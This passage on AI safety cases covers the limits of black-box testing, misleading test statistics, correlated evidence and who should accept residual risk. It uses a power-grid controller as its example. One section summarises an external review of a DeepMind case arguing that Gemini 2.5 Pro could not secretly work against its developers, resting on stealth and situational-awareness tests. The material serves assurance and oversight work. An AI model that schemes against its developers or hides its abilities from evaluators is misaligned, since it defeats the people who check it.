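Richard and colleagues conclude that the weak part of the safety case is the argument linking the test results to the claims. The claims may be clear and the results accurate, but the results no longer show how the system will behave in the field. The researchers inferred this mostly from the properties of agents and published descriptions of testing, not from experiments, and secret military programmes may have better methods. They think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent is trustworthy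 in one limited role, or that software checks the agent's most serious actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out.

The grid controller is easier to assess than these agents if it has a fixed network, a known list of sensors and no memory that persists between tasks. If its owner replaces it with a team of agents, much of the old safety case will no longer apply.

### How much black-box tests can support

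A review of an AI company's safety case reached a similar conclusion about tests that only observe what a model does. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers, partly because it did badly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use.

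Barrett and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot provide enough assurance on their own for a deployment where failure could be very serious. They base this conclusion on experience in other safety-critical industries, not on a new calculation. Their conclusion agrees with Kaur's finding that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

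### Misleading ways to report results

An accurate test result can still mislead people if the report omits how the testers obtained it. Suppose a report states that a controller passed a million tests. If the tests matched the operational profile, they would support a failure rate below three in a million. But if heatwaves make up 1% of real use and only 100 of the tests, the controller could fail in up to 3% of heatwave scenarios, which is 300 failures per million scenarios overall. A report should therefore give the mix of tests alongside their number.

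"We achieved 100% coverage" is just as incomplete without the list of conditions. The grid controller's 3-way array covers all 142,500 combinations of its 20 conditions. Suppose the testers add a 21st condition, how well power stations follow instructions, with five levels from fully to not at all. The same tests then cover only 89% of the 3-way combinations, because every test assumed that power stations follow instructions fully. All 19,000 missing combinations involve power stations that don't. The original 100% figure didn't show this gap because it counted only combinations of the 20 listed conditions.

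Several kinds of evidence can also look stronger together than they are. Suppose combination tests, long simulations and a rare-failure search each miss one dangerous fault in ten. If they missed faults independently, all three would miss only one in 1,000. But if half of each method's misses occur because all three use a simulator that cannot produce the cause, all three will miss at least one fault in 20. Barrett and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in DeepMind's case, where the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. For each pair of results, an assessor should ask what single mistake would make both wrong.

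Reports sometimes also derive a failure rate from how engineers built a system. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good engineering practice helps but point out that it does not guarantee an extremely low failure rate. In 2011 they found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still could not agree on what rate a developer could claim after following its recommended practices.

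### When the evidence falls short

Suppose the assessor can only support a claim of one dangerous failure in 1,000 years, ten times the owner's target rate. The owner could reject the controller and keep the existing operators and software. That would avoid a new risk but not all risk, since people and conventional software were running the Iberian grid when it collapsed. To compare the options fairly, the owner also needs an estimate of the failure rate without the AI.

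The owner could instead deploy the controller in a narrower domain, such as mild weather with every line in service. This is the best choice if the evidence is weak for only a few conditions and operators can recognise them in time to take over.

The remaining choice is to accept the higher risk openly. At one dangerous failure per 1,000 years, a single grid has about a 1% chance of such a failure in ten years. If 100 grids used the same controller, they would together have about one in that time. People who have to accept the risk need to know both figures.

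Littlewood and Strigini prefer an openly relaxed requirement to a strict one that nobody can verify. They criticised the rules for aircraft software because regulators demanded an extremely low failure rate that nobody could demonstrate, then certified the software by other methods that were not sufficient to show it met that rate. The public then bears a risk that no one has stated. Requirements have also become stricter without matching progress in ways to check them. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one required 20 years earlier.

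Testers should not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Richard and colleagues describe how, in the military, the authority that decides whether to use a system is usually outside the testing organisation and also weighs need, cost and time. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgement, and it makes the provider responsible for managing the risk. For a power grid, the provider and the owner both have a financial interest in the decision, while the people who would lose heating or hospital care have little say. A regulator that answers to an elected government is therefore better placed to decide on those people's behalf whether to accept the risk, using an assessment that neither the provider nor the owner controls.

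The decision also needs an end date, because the evidence becomes outdated. Richard and colleagues recommend stating when evidence expires and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. Permission for the grid controller could last a year, and end sooner if engineers retrain it, if the grid's layout changes, or if the overrides act more often than assumed in the safety case. A named official would then have to review the new evidence before the controller could continue operating.
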